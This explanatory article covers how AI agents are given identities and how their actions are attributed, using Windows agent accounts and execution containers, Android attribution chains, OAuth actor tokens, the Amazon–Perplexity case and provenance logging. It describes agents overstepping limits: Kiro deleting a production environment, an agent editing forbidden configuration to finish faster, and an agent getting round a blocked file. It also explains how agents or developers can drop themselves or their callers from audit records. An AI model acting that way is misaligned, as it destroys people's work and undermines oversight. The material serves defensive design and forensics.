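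Much of the remaining dispute is about blame. Amazon's "user error" explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the employees were explaining why it tried to. Both explanations can be true, because the deletion required both the broad role and Kiro's use of it.

Amazon later introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder thinks these measures fit poorly with Amazon's explanation. But peer review would also catch a bad manual change, so the new requirement isn't evidence that Kiro made the decision. It does support the employees' claim that the engineers had worked without a second approval. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

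A separate role for Kiro would have prevented the outage only if that role had lacked permission to delete. With the same broad permissions as the engineer, Kiro could have caused the same damage, although AWS's records would have shown the agent's role instead of the engineer's.

### Agent accounts and workspaces in Windows

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's applications. Windows gives the agent a standard account, without administrator rights, and runs its actions under that account instead of the user's. The user can share files with the agent as they would with another person who uses the same PC, and can withdraw access at any time.

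The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), this lets the agent and the user work at the same time and limits how much of the user's desktop the agent can see. Each agent has its own workspace and permissions, so giving one agent access to a folder doesn't give the others access. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC.

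In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Users could remove that access only by turning the feature off. Later preview builds ask for consent and have a settings page for each agent, with the options "Allow Always," "Ask every time" and "Never allow." Each option applies to all six folders.

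This arrangement protects saved credentials better than it protects documents. An agent account has limited access to the rest of the user's profile, so it should not be able to read the files where command-line tools keep their tokens. But if the developer keeps bank details in Documents and chooses "Allow Always," the agent can read and change them. It can also open any folder available to every signed-in account, and by default it can use any application installed for all users.

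The newer preview builds also run registered local tool servers inside the workspace by default, and Windows prompts the user for permission before an agent can run one. This is a clear improvement over starting them under the user's account.

Microsoft (2025) promises that Windows will attribute every action in a workspace to an agent identity separate from the user. In its security principles, Microsoft also states that Windows should provide a tamper-evident log, but an organization that needs one has to check that its version of Windows produces it.

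The separate accounts have had odd side effects. When a user tries to shut down the PC while Copilot is working, Windows may warn that someone else is still using it. On some company computers, agent account profiles remained after the agent had finished, and Microsoft was working on a fix. Both problems arise because Windows was designed to treat each account holder as a long-term human user.

Microsoft's support page still described agent accounts and workspaces as a preview when the company last updated it in December 2025.

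### Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft introduced a more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which developers can build into their own agents. MXC runs code in a sandbox under a policy that the developer or an administrator writes and the agent can't change.

Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but it should not edit that configuration. It might try to do so anyway to finish faster. If the policy makes the configuration files read-only, the container should block the edit whatever the model decides.

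The Kiro case would be harder to handle this way because the deleted environment was in the cloud. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) explains that a sandbox can't control whether a logged-in identity is allowed to change something on a remote service. The sandbox could block the agent from reaching AWS altogether, but if the agent needs AWS for legitimate work, the role's permissions have to prevent the deletion.

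Developers can put the entire agent in a container or only parts of it, such as its tools or the code it generates. Containing only the generated code is simpler, but it leaves the agent's own file-reading tools outside. Containing the whole agent includes those tools, but the container must still allow a connection to the model's provider.

Process isolation runs the agent or its code in a restricted process within the user's environment. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends this for coding agents because it is fast. Process isolation limits access but doesn't give the agent its own user account, so the agent's actions would still appear under the user's name in a record that lists only accounts.

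**Session isolation.** The agent runs in a separate Windows session under its own account, either a local account or a cloud identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts. Windows attributes everything the container does to that account. The agent can't access the user's clipboard, keyboard input or desktop, so it can't type into the user's windows or imitate them. Microsoft's first version was for work that doesn't need a visible desktop.

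With **tagging**, the agent stays in the user's session, and Windows can mark its processes and access tokens as belonging to an agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes this for a coding agent such as GitHub Copilot. A tag would improve the record of the agent's actions. A tag alone wouldn't reduce the agent's access, unlike disclaiming on macOS, which changes whose privacy settings apply. Some other control has to use the tag, for example by refusing a tagged process access to company mail.

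| | Process isolation | Session isolation | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account the agent uses | The user's | Its own | The user's |
| What limits its access | A policy for files and network addresses | The account's permissions and a policy | Nothing, unless another control uses the tag |
| What an account log can show | The user | The agent | The user, with a mark for the agent |
| Main weakness | Weak attribution | More setup, and less access to the user's open work | Depends on every record keeping the tag |
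| Status in early December 2026 | Generally available | Offered through MXC, but check whether it is still experimental | Promised for sign-in records |

MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Microsoft had warned in its June preview notes that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It also classed session isolation as experimental and required a test version of Windows for it. CodeReport Global's October article is ambiguous about whether session isolation is still experimental, and it advises against treating general availability as a security certification. A team that wants session isolation should confirm that the exact Windows version supports it before designing around separate accounts.

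Tagging is further behind, as Microsoft said in October only that Windows would "soon" enable Entra to help distinguish agent activity from user activity. Once this is available, testers should check whether processes started by the agent keep the tag, whether the agent can remove it, and whether services outside Microsoft record it. A tag that disappears when the agent opens another shell would be worse than no tag, because investigators might assume that every untagged action came from the user.

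Support also varies by agent. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that work with MXC, and Claude Code among those that will work with it later. Nair (2026), in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, reports that companies will be able to set MXC policies through Intune, Microsoft's system for managing computers, but that in November this was in private preview and covered only process isolation. Administrators in the preview can deny an agent access to a folder, or make the folder read-only or writable for the agent.

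### Choosing an account arrangement

Organizations can run an agent under the user's account, a shared service account, an account of its own, or a temporary identity for each task. A *service account* is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person.

| Arrangement | Access | Attribution | Withdrawal | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's account | Everything the user can reach, unless a sandbox limits it | Account logs name the user | Often interrupts the user's own work | Almost none |
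| Shared service account | Everything any of its agents needs | Logs name neither the agent nor the person | Stops every agent that shares it | Low until someone has to replace its password or key |
| One account per agent | Can match one agent's job | Logs name the agent, but not the task or person | Stops one agent | Someone must create, review and delete accounts |
| One identity per task | Can match one task | Logs can identify the particular run | Ends when the identity expires, or earlier if someone revokes it | Needs a system that issues identities automatically |

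A shared service account can be worse for attribution than the user's account. If ten agents use it, a log entry doesn't even narrow the search to one person's activity. Its permissions also tend to grow, because each new agent may need extra ones and nobody wants to break the others by removing any.

One account per agent is practical for a small number of long-running agents. On a Mac, the developer can create a standard account, run the agent there and share only the project folder. File permissions normally stop the agent from opening the developer's Documents folder, even if Terminal has Full Disk Access. Other folders may be readable by every account on the computer, so the developer should try opening a few sensitive files from the new account. The setup works only if the developer doesn't copy personal tokens into the new account.

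Creating accounts by hand is difficult when agents exist for only minutes. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* argues that people will either skip registration or find that it delays everything, which encourages them to run agents outside the controls. In its design, the platform instead checks what a running program is and where it runs, then issues a credential that expires within minutes. The system withdraws access by no longer renewing the credential. It also checks a kill switch before each action, so that access can be withdrawn faster.

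The design needs a helper program beside each agent, and its checks slow every request. If the checking service fails, agents can't work. The paper doesn't measure how often the service fails or how well the system limits agents, so the drawbacks are easier to establish than the benefits.

Windows 365 for Agents, which runs each agent on a cloud PC, comes fairly close to one identity per task. The agent has a dedicated account, and Microsoft ties the identity to the session instead of the device. According to Microsoft's description of the authentication model, tokens work only on that cloud PC, which the service resets before reuse so that no credentials remain. But if an agent performs five tasks in one session, the account and token alone won't separate them.

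For production systems like the one in the Kiro case, temporary identities are probably worth the effort, because a task that only needs to update a service can receive an identity that has no right to delete it. For a developer working on one computer, a separate account is usually enough. If the agent has to stay in the developer's session, a sandbox is the next best choice, though account logs may still name the developer.

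### When a separate account isn't enough

An agent with its own account can still act with a person's permissions. Red Canary describes cloud agents that have their own identities in Entra but receive delegated permissions to act on behalf of users. If an administrator asks such an agent to manage accounts, it can use the administrator's roles. The agent's directory entry may therefore look harmless, so a reviewer has to check its delegated permissions too.

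The agent may also have access that its user lacks. Nair gives the example of a company that blocks employees from reading company mail on computers that don't meet its security rules. An employee on such a computer might get around the block by asking an agent to retrieve the messages. A separate account makes this worse unless the company also applies the employee's restrictions to the agent, as the intersection rule would.

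Credentials for other services have to be set up separately. If the developer uses their own token to sign the agent's account in to GitHub, the computer may attribute an action to the agent while GitHub attributes it to the developer. Giving the agent its own GitHub account would make the two records agree, and the developer could then limit that account to one project.

A separate account doesn't identify the person behind a task when several people use the same agent. Suppose six engineers can give work to an agent called `deploy-agent`, and it deletes a database. The log would correctly show `deploy-agent`, but any of the six could have made the request. If the agent had used an engineer's account, the log would at least have shown that engineer's name, so moving to a separate account can remove information that an investigator needs.

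Windows 365 for Agents addresses this with an audit view that, according to Microsoft, links the user's original prompt to the sign-ins of both the user and the agent, and to records of the data the agent accessed. An organization without such a system can keep its own record of who submitted each task, with a task number that also appears in the agent's logs. It could also use access tokens that identify both the user and the agent. For scheduled work, the record should include whoever created the schedule and whoever last changed its instructions.

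## Naming every actor in a request

When `deploy-agent` deletes a database, the name of the engineer who assigned the task can appear in the database's log only if it arrived with the request. An *actor chain* is the ordered list of people and programs that a request passed through. Android apps have been able to attach one to requests for private data since Android 12, and a standard for web services has had a field for one since 2020. With a chain, the receiver has more information than the identity of the last caller. But a program in the middle can usually leave out whoever called it, sometimes for good reasons, so a short chain is weak evidence that nobody else took part.

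### Call chains in Quire

Years before Gorski's study, *Quire* (Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, 2011) proposed a remedy for Android's loss of the original caller's identity. It extended Android so that a call also carried the identities of the earlier callers.

Their example is an app without location permission, EvilApp, that asks a trusted mapping app for the phone's position. With Quire, the request goes through these steps:

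1. EvilApp calls the mapping app. Android's messaging system supplies EvilApp's identity, which EvilApp can't alter.
2. The mapping app calls Android's location service, and code that Quire adds to the call passes along EvilApp's identity.
3. The location service adds the mapping app's identity, which again comes from Android, and now has both callers in order.
4. The service checks whether each of them has location permission. EvilApp doesn't, so the service refuses.

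Unlike IPC Inspection, Quire lets the mapping app drop EvilApp from the list and make the request on its own authority. A narrow helper, such as the calendar helper from the earlier example, could therefore keep working. But the location service then has no record of EvilApp. Quire uses the same list for permission checks and attribution, so a helper that relies on its own permission must also hide its caller.

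Only the last caller on the list is certain. The earlier identities are text that the last caller passes along and could have made up. Dietz and colleagues argue that the last caller has no reason to invent names, because an extra name can only reduce what it may do. This is a good argument about permissions but a weak one about attribution, because a malicious app with location permission could shift blame to another app with the same permission by adding its name, without losing any access.

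For receivers that need proof, Quire lets an app attach to a message an authentication code computed with a secret key that the app shares with a trusted part of the operating system. In one of the researchers' test applications, an app sends a purchase order with such a code to a payment app, which asks the user to confirm it. The operating system checks the code and forwards the order, with the names of both apps, to the payment company's server. The server can then verify which phone sent the order, which app created it, and that the payment app didn't change it. It still relies on the payment app's report that the user consented, and an attacker with full control of the phone can forge everything.

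The added delay was small even on a 2010 phone. Carrying the chain added about 70 microseconds to one call, a 21% slowdown for a call that did nothing else, and about a millisecond to a chain of ten apps. Checking a coded message took longer, at least 556 microseconds, but the phone could still sign and check every screen touch at its normal maximum of 60 a second.

Adoption was a bigger obstacle. In the prototype, developers had to mark each function that should carry the chain with an `auth` flag and recompile their apps. Older apps still worked but didn't pass the chain on, so an older app in the middle of a request would have hidden every caller before it. Dietz and colleagues said a production version would carry the chain on all calls automatically.

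### Attribution chains in Android 12

Android's developers added a related feature, `AttributionSource`, in Android 12 because the system was recording some accesses twice. OmniROM's *Runtime permission attribution improvements*, a copy of the note that accompanied the change, explains that when one app fetched contacts for another, the permission check recorded that the second app had obtained them through the first. The fetch itself then created another record, which named only the first app. Android's privacy screens had built-in rules to merge the two records, but phone makers might not have followed those rules.

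Android Developers' *AttributionSource* describes how apps now build a chain that produces a single record. For example, a chat app might request a colleague's number from an AI assistant, which then requests it from an address book app.

1. The chat app sends the assistant its *attribution source*, an object that contains its package name and user ID. (Android gives each app its own user ID.)
2. The assistant creates a context, the object through which an Android app requests data, and lists the chat app as the next to receive the data. It sends the resulting attribution source to the address book app.
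3. The address book app checks that this source belongs to the assistant, then creates its own context with the assistant as the next recipient.
4. The address book app requests the contacts through that context, and Android checks whether all three apps have permission to read contacts. If one doesn't, the request fails with a security error.
5. If all three do, Android releases the contacts. It records that the address book app read them, the assistant received them from the address book app, and the chat app received them from the assistant.

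Every app in the request needs the contacts permission because each one receives the contacts. Otherwise, the chat app could get them without permission by asking the assistant, which is called permission re-delegation. Android makes this check itself, so the assistant's developer doesn't have to write one, as long as the assistant lists its caller. macOS also traces a request through a chain of programs, but it applies the settings of only one of them.

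The assistant can omit the chat app by requesting the contacts through its ordinary context. Android then checks only the assistant and the address book app, and records no caller before the assistant. Android can't treat the missing caller as an error, because the request looks the same as one the assistant makes for its own use. The probe that Akanji and colleagues tested stayed out of Android's access log in a similar way.

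An intermediary that omits *itself* is easier to catch. If the assistant forwarded the chat app's attribution source unchanged, the address book app could call `enforceCallingUid`, which raises a security error when the source doesn't belong to the actual caller. But the address book app's developer has to include that call.

The note that OmniROM preserves describes the chains as unforgeable, but the Android Developers documentation lists an exception. Because callers don't always supply an attribution source, an app can name one other app as the recipient without that app's participation. Every app in a longer chain must participate. If a two-app record shows that the assistant read contacts for the chat app, it may therefore rest only on the assistant's claim, and an investigator should look for separate evidence that the chat app asked.

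### Libraries inside an app

An attribution chain lists whole apps, but most apps contain libraries, which are code from other developers that runs with the app's identity and permissions. If a company builds an AI agent into its app as a library, Android records any reading of the user's contacts under the app's name, whether the agent or the company's own code did it.

Since Android 11, a developer can investigate this from inside the app. Android Developers' *Audit access to data* explains how to register a function that runs whenever the app or one of its libraries accesses private data. The function usually runs at the point of access, so it can record the stack, which normally shows whether the request came from the library. When data arrives later, as with location updates that the app has subscribed to, the function receives only a short message. For location, this message includes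 an identifier for the part of the program that was waiting for the update.

Developers can also give each part of an app an *attribution tag*, a label such as `sharePhotos` that appears in these audit records. An app written for Android 12 or later must declare its tags in its manifest. If it uses one it hasn't declared, Android substitutes an empty tag and writes a warning to the log.

In an app with an agent, the developer could create a separate tagged context for the agent's tools. The audit would then distinguish contacts the agent looked up from those the user opened with a button, even if the same function read both. This works only if the tools consistently use that context. The developer chooses the tags, and the library runs in the same process as the rest of the app, so tags help an honest developer find a problem but give an outsider little proof. They also don't restrict what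 the library can read.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Requests to web services leave the device, so the service can't inspect the phone or computer to see which program sent them. It relies on what the request contains, typically an *access token*, a credential that a trusted server issues for a limited time. Many services use the OAuth standard, which lets an application use a person's account without having the password. Many OAuth tokens contain *claims*, named pieces of information that the issuing server has signed.

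RFC 8693, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, describes how a program can exchange one token for another. An agent can use this when it has a token for one service and needs to call a second. The agent sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which identifies the person it is working for, and can add an *actor token*, which identifies the agent. The new token has a `sub` claim for the person and can have an `act` claim for the agent.

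The standard distinguishes *delegation*, in which the token names both the user and the agent, from *impersonation*, in which it names only the user. A service that receives an impersonation token cannot detect from it that an agent was involved. An agent that sends only the user's token in the exchange typically gets an impersonation token back.

Suppose an engineer, Alice, asks a coordinating agent called `release-agent` to publish a new version of a product. The coordinating agent gives the database work to a subagent, `deploy-agent`. If both exchanges preserve the chain, the token that reaches the database would contain:

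```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "database-service",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deploy-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "release-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The `aud` claim identifies the service that should accept the token. A real token would also include its issuer and an expiry time. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, `deploy-agent`, and the `act` claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, `release-agent`. The request went from Alice to `release-agent` to `deploy-agent`.

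Now suppose `deploy-agent` ignores the token it received and requests a new one in its own name, as OAuth also allows:

```json
{
  "sub": "deploy-agent",
  "aud": "database-service"
}
```

This token is valid and correctly identifies the program that called the database. But it doesn't show that the request came from Alice or passed through `release-agent`. The database applies only the permissions of `deploy-agent`, so it can't refuse the request on the grounds that Alice has no right to delete anything. If those permissions are broader than Alice's, she can use `deploy-agent` as a confused deputy.

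| Token | User it names | Agents it names | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, with the chain preserved | Alice | `deploy-agent` and `release-agent` | Nobody in this example |
| Impersonation | Alice | None | Both agents |
| Fresh token in the agent's own name | None | `deploy-agent` | Alice and `release-agent` |

An investigator might recover the missing names by matching timestamps in the database's log with those in the agents' logs. If Alice and another engineer had tasks running at the same time, this is unreliable unless both logs include the task number.

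In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that agents should never impersonate users and should work only under a user's delegation, which would rule out both the impersonation token and the fresh token. For scheduled work, the delegation could come from whoever created the schedule.

Developers can find out which kind of token an agent uses by having it call a test service that records the claims it receives. The test should include a subagent, which may drop the user's name even if the first agent preserves it.

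### Earlier actors in access decisions

A service that receives the nested token for Alice can log all three names, but when it decides whether to allow the request, RFC 8693 requires it to consider only the top-level claims, which include Alice's name, and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only." The database therefore may not use the presence of `release-agent` in the chain as a reason to refuse the request, whereas Android would refuse a request for contacts if any app in the chain lacked permission.

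These tokens can still support an intersection rule, but the server that issues them has to apply it. When `deploy-agent` exchanges the token it received from `release-agent`, that token still lists `release-agent` as its current actor, so the server can reduce the new token's permissions to fit that agent's limits. If the server does this at every exchange, the final token will have only the permissions that everyone in the chain may use, and the database won't need to examine the earlier actors.

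This puts a lot of trust in the issuing server. Its signature covers the whole token, but the standard doesn't require a signature from each actor. A compromised agent could present Alice's token from one task with an actor token from another. If the server checked each token separately but not whether they belonged together, it could issue a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. A user's token can include an optional claim, `may_act`, that specifies who may act for that user, and a server that checks it can reject some of these combinations.

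The number of `act` claims in a chain is not a reliable count of the agents involved, even if no one has falsified the chain. An agent that exchanges a token twice may appear twice, and the standard doesn't specify whether the server should merge the entries.

Ibrahim and Li object more broadly that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, while agents keep starting new tasks and subagents. They propose keeping delegations in a graph that a service checks for each request. An entry could expire after ten seconds or apply only inside the company's network, and removing it would end the access without waiting for a token to expire. This should work well inside one organization, but a service run by another company might not have access to the graph, so the request would still need to include its own evidence.

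### Agent claims in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft has added agent information to the tokens that Entra issues. According to Microsoft's documentation, the `xms_act_fct` claim records the kind of entity performing an action, and `xms_sub_fct` records the kind of entity on whose behalf it acts. The `azp` claim identifies the specific agent making the request, and `oid` identifies the specific subject it acts for.

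Whether these claims identify the person behind a task depends on how the agent signs in. When it works on a user's behalf, the token keeps the user's identity and lists the actor as the agent's *blueprint*, the parent from which an organization creates individual agent identities. An organization with ten agents from one blueprint should therefore also keep `azp` in its logs to tell the agents apart. When an agent works without a user, the token contains only claims about the agent, like the fresh token that `deploy-agent` requested.

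In a third arrangement, an organization assigns an agent its own user account, for services that expect a human user. The blueprint impersonates the agent identity, which then impersonates that account. If a log records only the subject's identifier, an investigator could easily mistake the agent for a person. The receiving service can tell them apart with Microsoft's `IsAgentUserIdentity()` check.

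Microsoft also says that ordinary services between an agent and the final receiver pass along the subject's type, so it should reach the receiver even if those services have no specific support for agents. But the four claims describe only a requesting agent and a subject, and don't list everyone in between in order. If `release-agent` and `deploy-agent` both ran in Entra, an investigator would probably still need both agents' sign-in records to tell which one started the work.

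### Proposed standards for longer chains

Several proposals at the IETF would fill the gaps in RFC 8693. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. They define six ways to handle a chain, which differ in whether the actors only declare it or a receiver can also verify it, and in how much of it the receiver sees, from every actor to only the current one.

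The choice about disclosure exists because a full chain can reveal a company's internal arrangements. If a travel agency's software passes a booking through five AI agents, the hotel may not need to see all of them. But if the hotel sees only the last agent, it has the same problem as with a log that names only the last caller, unless someone else keeps the full chain and will release it during an investigation.

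*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses OAuth's lack of a consistent way to describe actors across different types of token. The March version defines one structure for the `act` claim and adds a new claim, `sub_profile`, for the type of actor, so that software could recognize an AI agent without knowing its name. It also covers how to tie current and earlier actors to cryptographic keys, which would make it harder to use a stolen token or invent an earlier actor.

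None of this is a standard yet. Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after about six months. Prasad and colleagues addressed their April version to the IETF's SPICE working group and their June version, which expires on 17 December 2026, to the OAuth group. The April version of McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November, so anyone planning to use it should look for a newer one. For now, an organization that needs complete chains has to choose its own rules and make sure every agent and service it runs follows them.

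### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A request can include an agent's name only if the agent's developer adds it, and developers may have reasons not to. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over a browser agent that works in the customer's session without identifying itself.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The browser uses the customer's existing login, so Amazon receives the customer's identity and nothing that names the agent, as it would with an impersonation token.

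Amazon wanted Comet to announce the Assistant in its *user-agent string*, the text a browser sends to identify itself to websites. This would let Amazon log the agent's actions separately, but also block them. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarized in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon blocked Comet from customer accounts in August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string. Its main defense, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*, is that the Assistant only carries out purchases the user has directly requested. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising-driven shopping results.

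Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California computer crime laws. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that a district court ordered Perplexity in March to stop using Comet to make purchases on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit canceled that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. On the facts before the court, the customer was the person who accessed Amazon.

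The ruling decides who accessed Amazon's computers under two statutes, but not whether the customer or the model chose a particular purchase, or whether an agent must identify itself. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that Amazon can't use these laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine. That conclusion is broader than the opinion, in which Smith limited the holding to the record in this case. The court left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that counts as access, and whether it could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. It also said that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

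Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon can prove that the facts were different, the limits in Smith's opinion let it argue for a different result.

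Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords without seeing them. The block shows that a website can sometimes recognize an agent that doesn't identify itself, but a method good enough for blocking may not be accurate enough to establish who placed a disputed order.

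Amazon and Perplexity each have a reasonable concern about identification. Unless the agent identifies itself, Amazon can't easily tell from its records whether a customer or an agent bought the wrong item. But identification would also let Amazon, which has had its own AI agents since 2025, exclude competitors. Even if Perplexity agreed to change the user-agent string, the string would be weak evidence because the browser's maker decides what it contains and nobody signs it. A signed token with the customer as the subject and the Assistant as the actor would be better evidence, but it would make the agent just as easy to block.

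## Reconstructing who acted from process records

A website may be unable to tell whether a customer or an agent placed an order, but the computer where the agent ran can hold better evidence. Its operating system can log which processes started which others and what each one read, wrote or sent, even if the agent doesn't identify itself. This record, called *process provenance*, is good evidence of which program acted but much weaker evidence of why, because anything an agent has read could have influenced what it did next.

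### Processes, files and connections as a graph

Investigators usually arrange process records as a *provenance graph*. *Minos* (2026), a system for tracing attacks, defines this as a directed acyclic graph G = (V, E). V is the set of nodes, such as processes and files, and E is the set of edges, such as one process starting another. Network connections are usually nodes too. Each edge has a direction, and no path leads back to its starting point.

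If the arrows point from cause to effect, a few kinds of event cover most of what an agent does:

- Starting a process adds an arrow from the parent to the child.
- Reading a file adds an arrow from the file to the process.
- Writing a file adds an arrow from the process to the file.
- Sending data adds an arrow from the process to the connection, and receiving data adds one in the other direction.

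When the agent in the first section ran `cat` on the bank file, the text took the path `accounts.txt` → `cat` → agent. A process that reads a file and then rewrites it would create a loop in the graph, so some systems add a new node whenever a file or process changes. If the agent edited its notes, the old and new versions would then be separate nodes, with the agent between them.

### BackTracker's backward search

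*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) introduced BackTracker, a tool for finding out how an intruder got into a computer. An administrator gives it a *detection point*, such as a file with the wrong contents, and BackTracker reads the log backward. For each file and process it adds to a graph, it sets a time limit and ignores anything that affected that item later.

In their worked example, the administrator knows that file X has the wrong contents by time 10.

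| Time | Event | What BackTracker does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | Events that don't affect file X | Ignores them |
| 6 | Process C writes file X | Adds C, with a time limit of 6 |
| 5 | C reads file 1 | Adds file 1, with a limit of 5 |
| 4 | Process A starts C | Adds A, with a limit of 4 |
| 3 | A reads file 0 | Adds file 0 |
| 2 | An event that affects nothing in the graph | Ignores it |
| 1 | Process B writes file 1 | Adds B |
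| 0 | A starts B | Adds an arrow from A to B |

If C had read another file at time 7, BackTracker would have left that file out, because it couldn't have affected what C wrote at time 6.

To test the tool on real attacks, King and Chen connected a deliberately vulnerable computer to the internet. On 12 March 2003 they found that its login program had been replaced. The backward search reduced that day's log from about 1.2 million events to 9,825, and filters then reduced those to 28. The filters removed files that no process had changed, small helper processes, and a few shared files, such as the shell's command history, that linked the attack to a researcher's logins.

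The attacker had entered through the web server and downloaded a malicious program, but the program replaced the login program only after one of the researchers noticed the strange file and ran it out of curiosity. A list of parent processes alone would have pointed to the researcher. The graph also included the file's history, which led back to the web server. An agent that follows a stranger's README is in a similar position to the researcher, so an investigator needs to trace the files an agent used as well as the processes that started it.

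Logging added almost no measurable overhead during the real attacks, when the computer was mostly idle. When King and Chen simulated an attack on a computer they kept very busy, logging slowed the system by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of compressed logs a day. Searching those logs took three hours at first, but 26 seconds after the researchers moved the events into a database.

BackTracker can't follow information once it leaves the computer. If an intruder steals a password and uses it to log in the next day, the tool can trace damage back to that login but can't connect the login to the theft. Most agents create a similar gap because the model runs on a remote server. The log can show that the agent exchanged encrypted data with the server, but not which text led to the next command.

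### What PASS, Linux Provenance Modules and CamFlow added

PASS (Provenance-Aware Storage System) changed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to record the history of files automatically. According to *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, by Bates, Tian and colleagues, PASS linked a process's output to all its input files, its command line and its environment. PASS assumed that nobody would tamper with these records.

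Bates and colleagues designed Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) for computers that an attacker might already have broken into. LPM adds more than 170 recording points to the kernel, each directly after a permission check. It uses security policies to stop ordinary programs from changing its records, and a hardware chip to help detect a modified kernel. If LPM can't record an action, it blocks the action. This prevents gaps in the records, but an attacker who exhausts LPM's resources can make the whole computer stop working.

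LPM records an action only after the permission check succeeds, so it has no record of denied attempts. If an agent tried to open a forbidden file and then found another way to get the contents, LPM would record only the second attempt. An investigator would need a separate log of refusals to see that the agent had worked around a block.

CamFlow's main advance was to make such a system easier to maintain. Two of its developers had worked on earlier systems, PASS and LPM, and had given up keeping them compatible with new versions of Linux. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, by Pasquier, Han and colleagues, reports that PASS modified 87 existing kernel files, LPM 74 and CamFlow 9. CamFlow can also limit recording to selected programs and whatever they affect, which would suit someone interested mainly in an agent. But a narrower record may omit the cause that an investigator later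 needs.

| System | Slowdown when building the Linux kernel | Slowdown on a simulated mail server | Other measured costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 15.6% | 11.5% | 1.3 GB of records from the kernel build |
| LPM | 2.7% | 7.5% | 3.7 GB of raw records from the kernel build |
| CamFlow, recording everything | 2% | 11% | Up to 22% slower on cloud software tests |

These tests used different computers and recorded different amounts of detail, so the table can't show which system is fastest. None of them involved an AI agent. But building the kernel starts many short processes, as a coding agent does when it compiles and tests software, so the low overhead of LPM and CamFlow is encouraging.

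Storage is a bigger concern than speed. LPM produced 3.7 GB of records during a build of about ten minutes. Compression reduced this to 450 MB, but the compressed form was slow to search. A searchable copy took 1.6 GB of memory and could list all 17,696 ancestors of one item in 21 milliseconds. Signing every network packet also cut the speed of a network test from 4,480 megabits per second to 482.

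### When every earlier input is a possible cause

Long-running programs cause *dependency explosion* in provenance graphs. The operating system can record what a process read and wrote, but not how it used the information in between, so the graph has to treat every earlier input as a possible cause of every later output.

Suppose an agent is working on a software project. The agent and the commands it starts read 340 items, including source files, web pages and test results. The agent then writes one file, `deploy.sh`, which contains a harmful line. Any of the 340 items could have led to that line, because they were all read before the write.

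Suppose the records also show where each tool call began and ended. The call that wrote `deploy.sh` ran a script that combined 17 template files. If the investigator assumes that a tool call depends only on what that call read, 17 candidates remain, about one-twentieth of the earlier list.

Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, divide ordinary programs in much the same way. Long-running programs usually repeat a loop, handling one request or event each time. They examined 94 such programs and found this structure in all of them. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a *unit* and links an output to the inputs of the same unit.

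A single request may need several units. In the Apache web server, for example, one part puts each incoming request in a queue, and another part takes it out and answers it. BEEP therefore runs each program on typical tasks beforehand to find the memory operations that pass work between units. It then adds code to the program to log those operations and the start of each unit.

In one test, Lee and colleagues simulated a user who clicked a link in a phishing email and downloaded a malicious program through Firefox. The standard log connected Firefox to 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. BEEP identified the correct website and email, and reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23.

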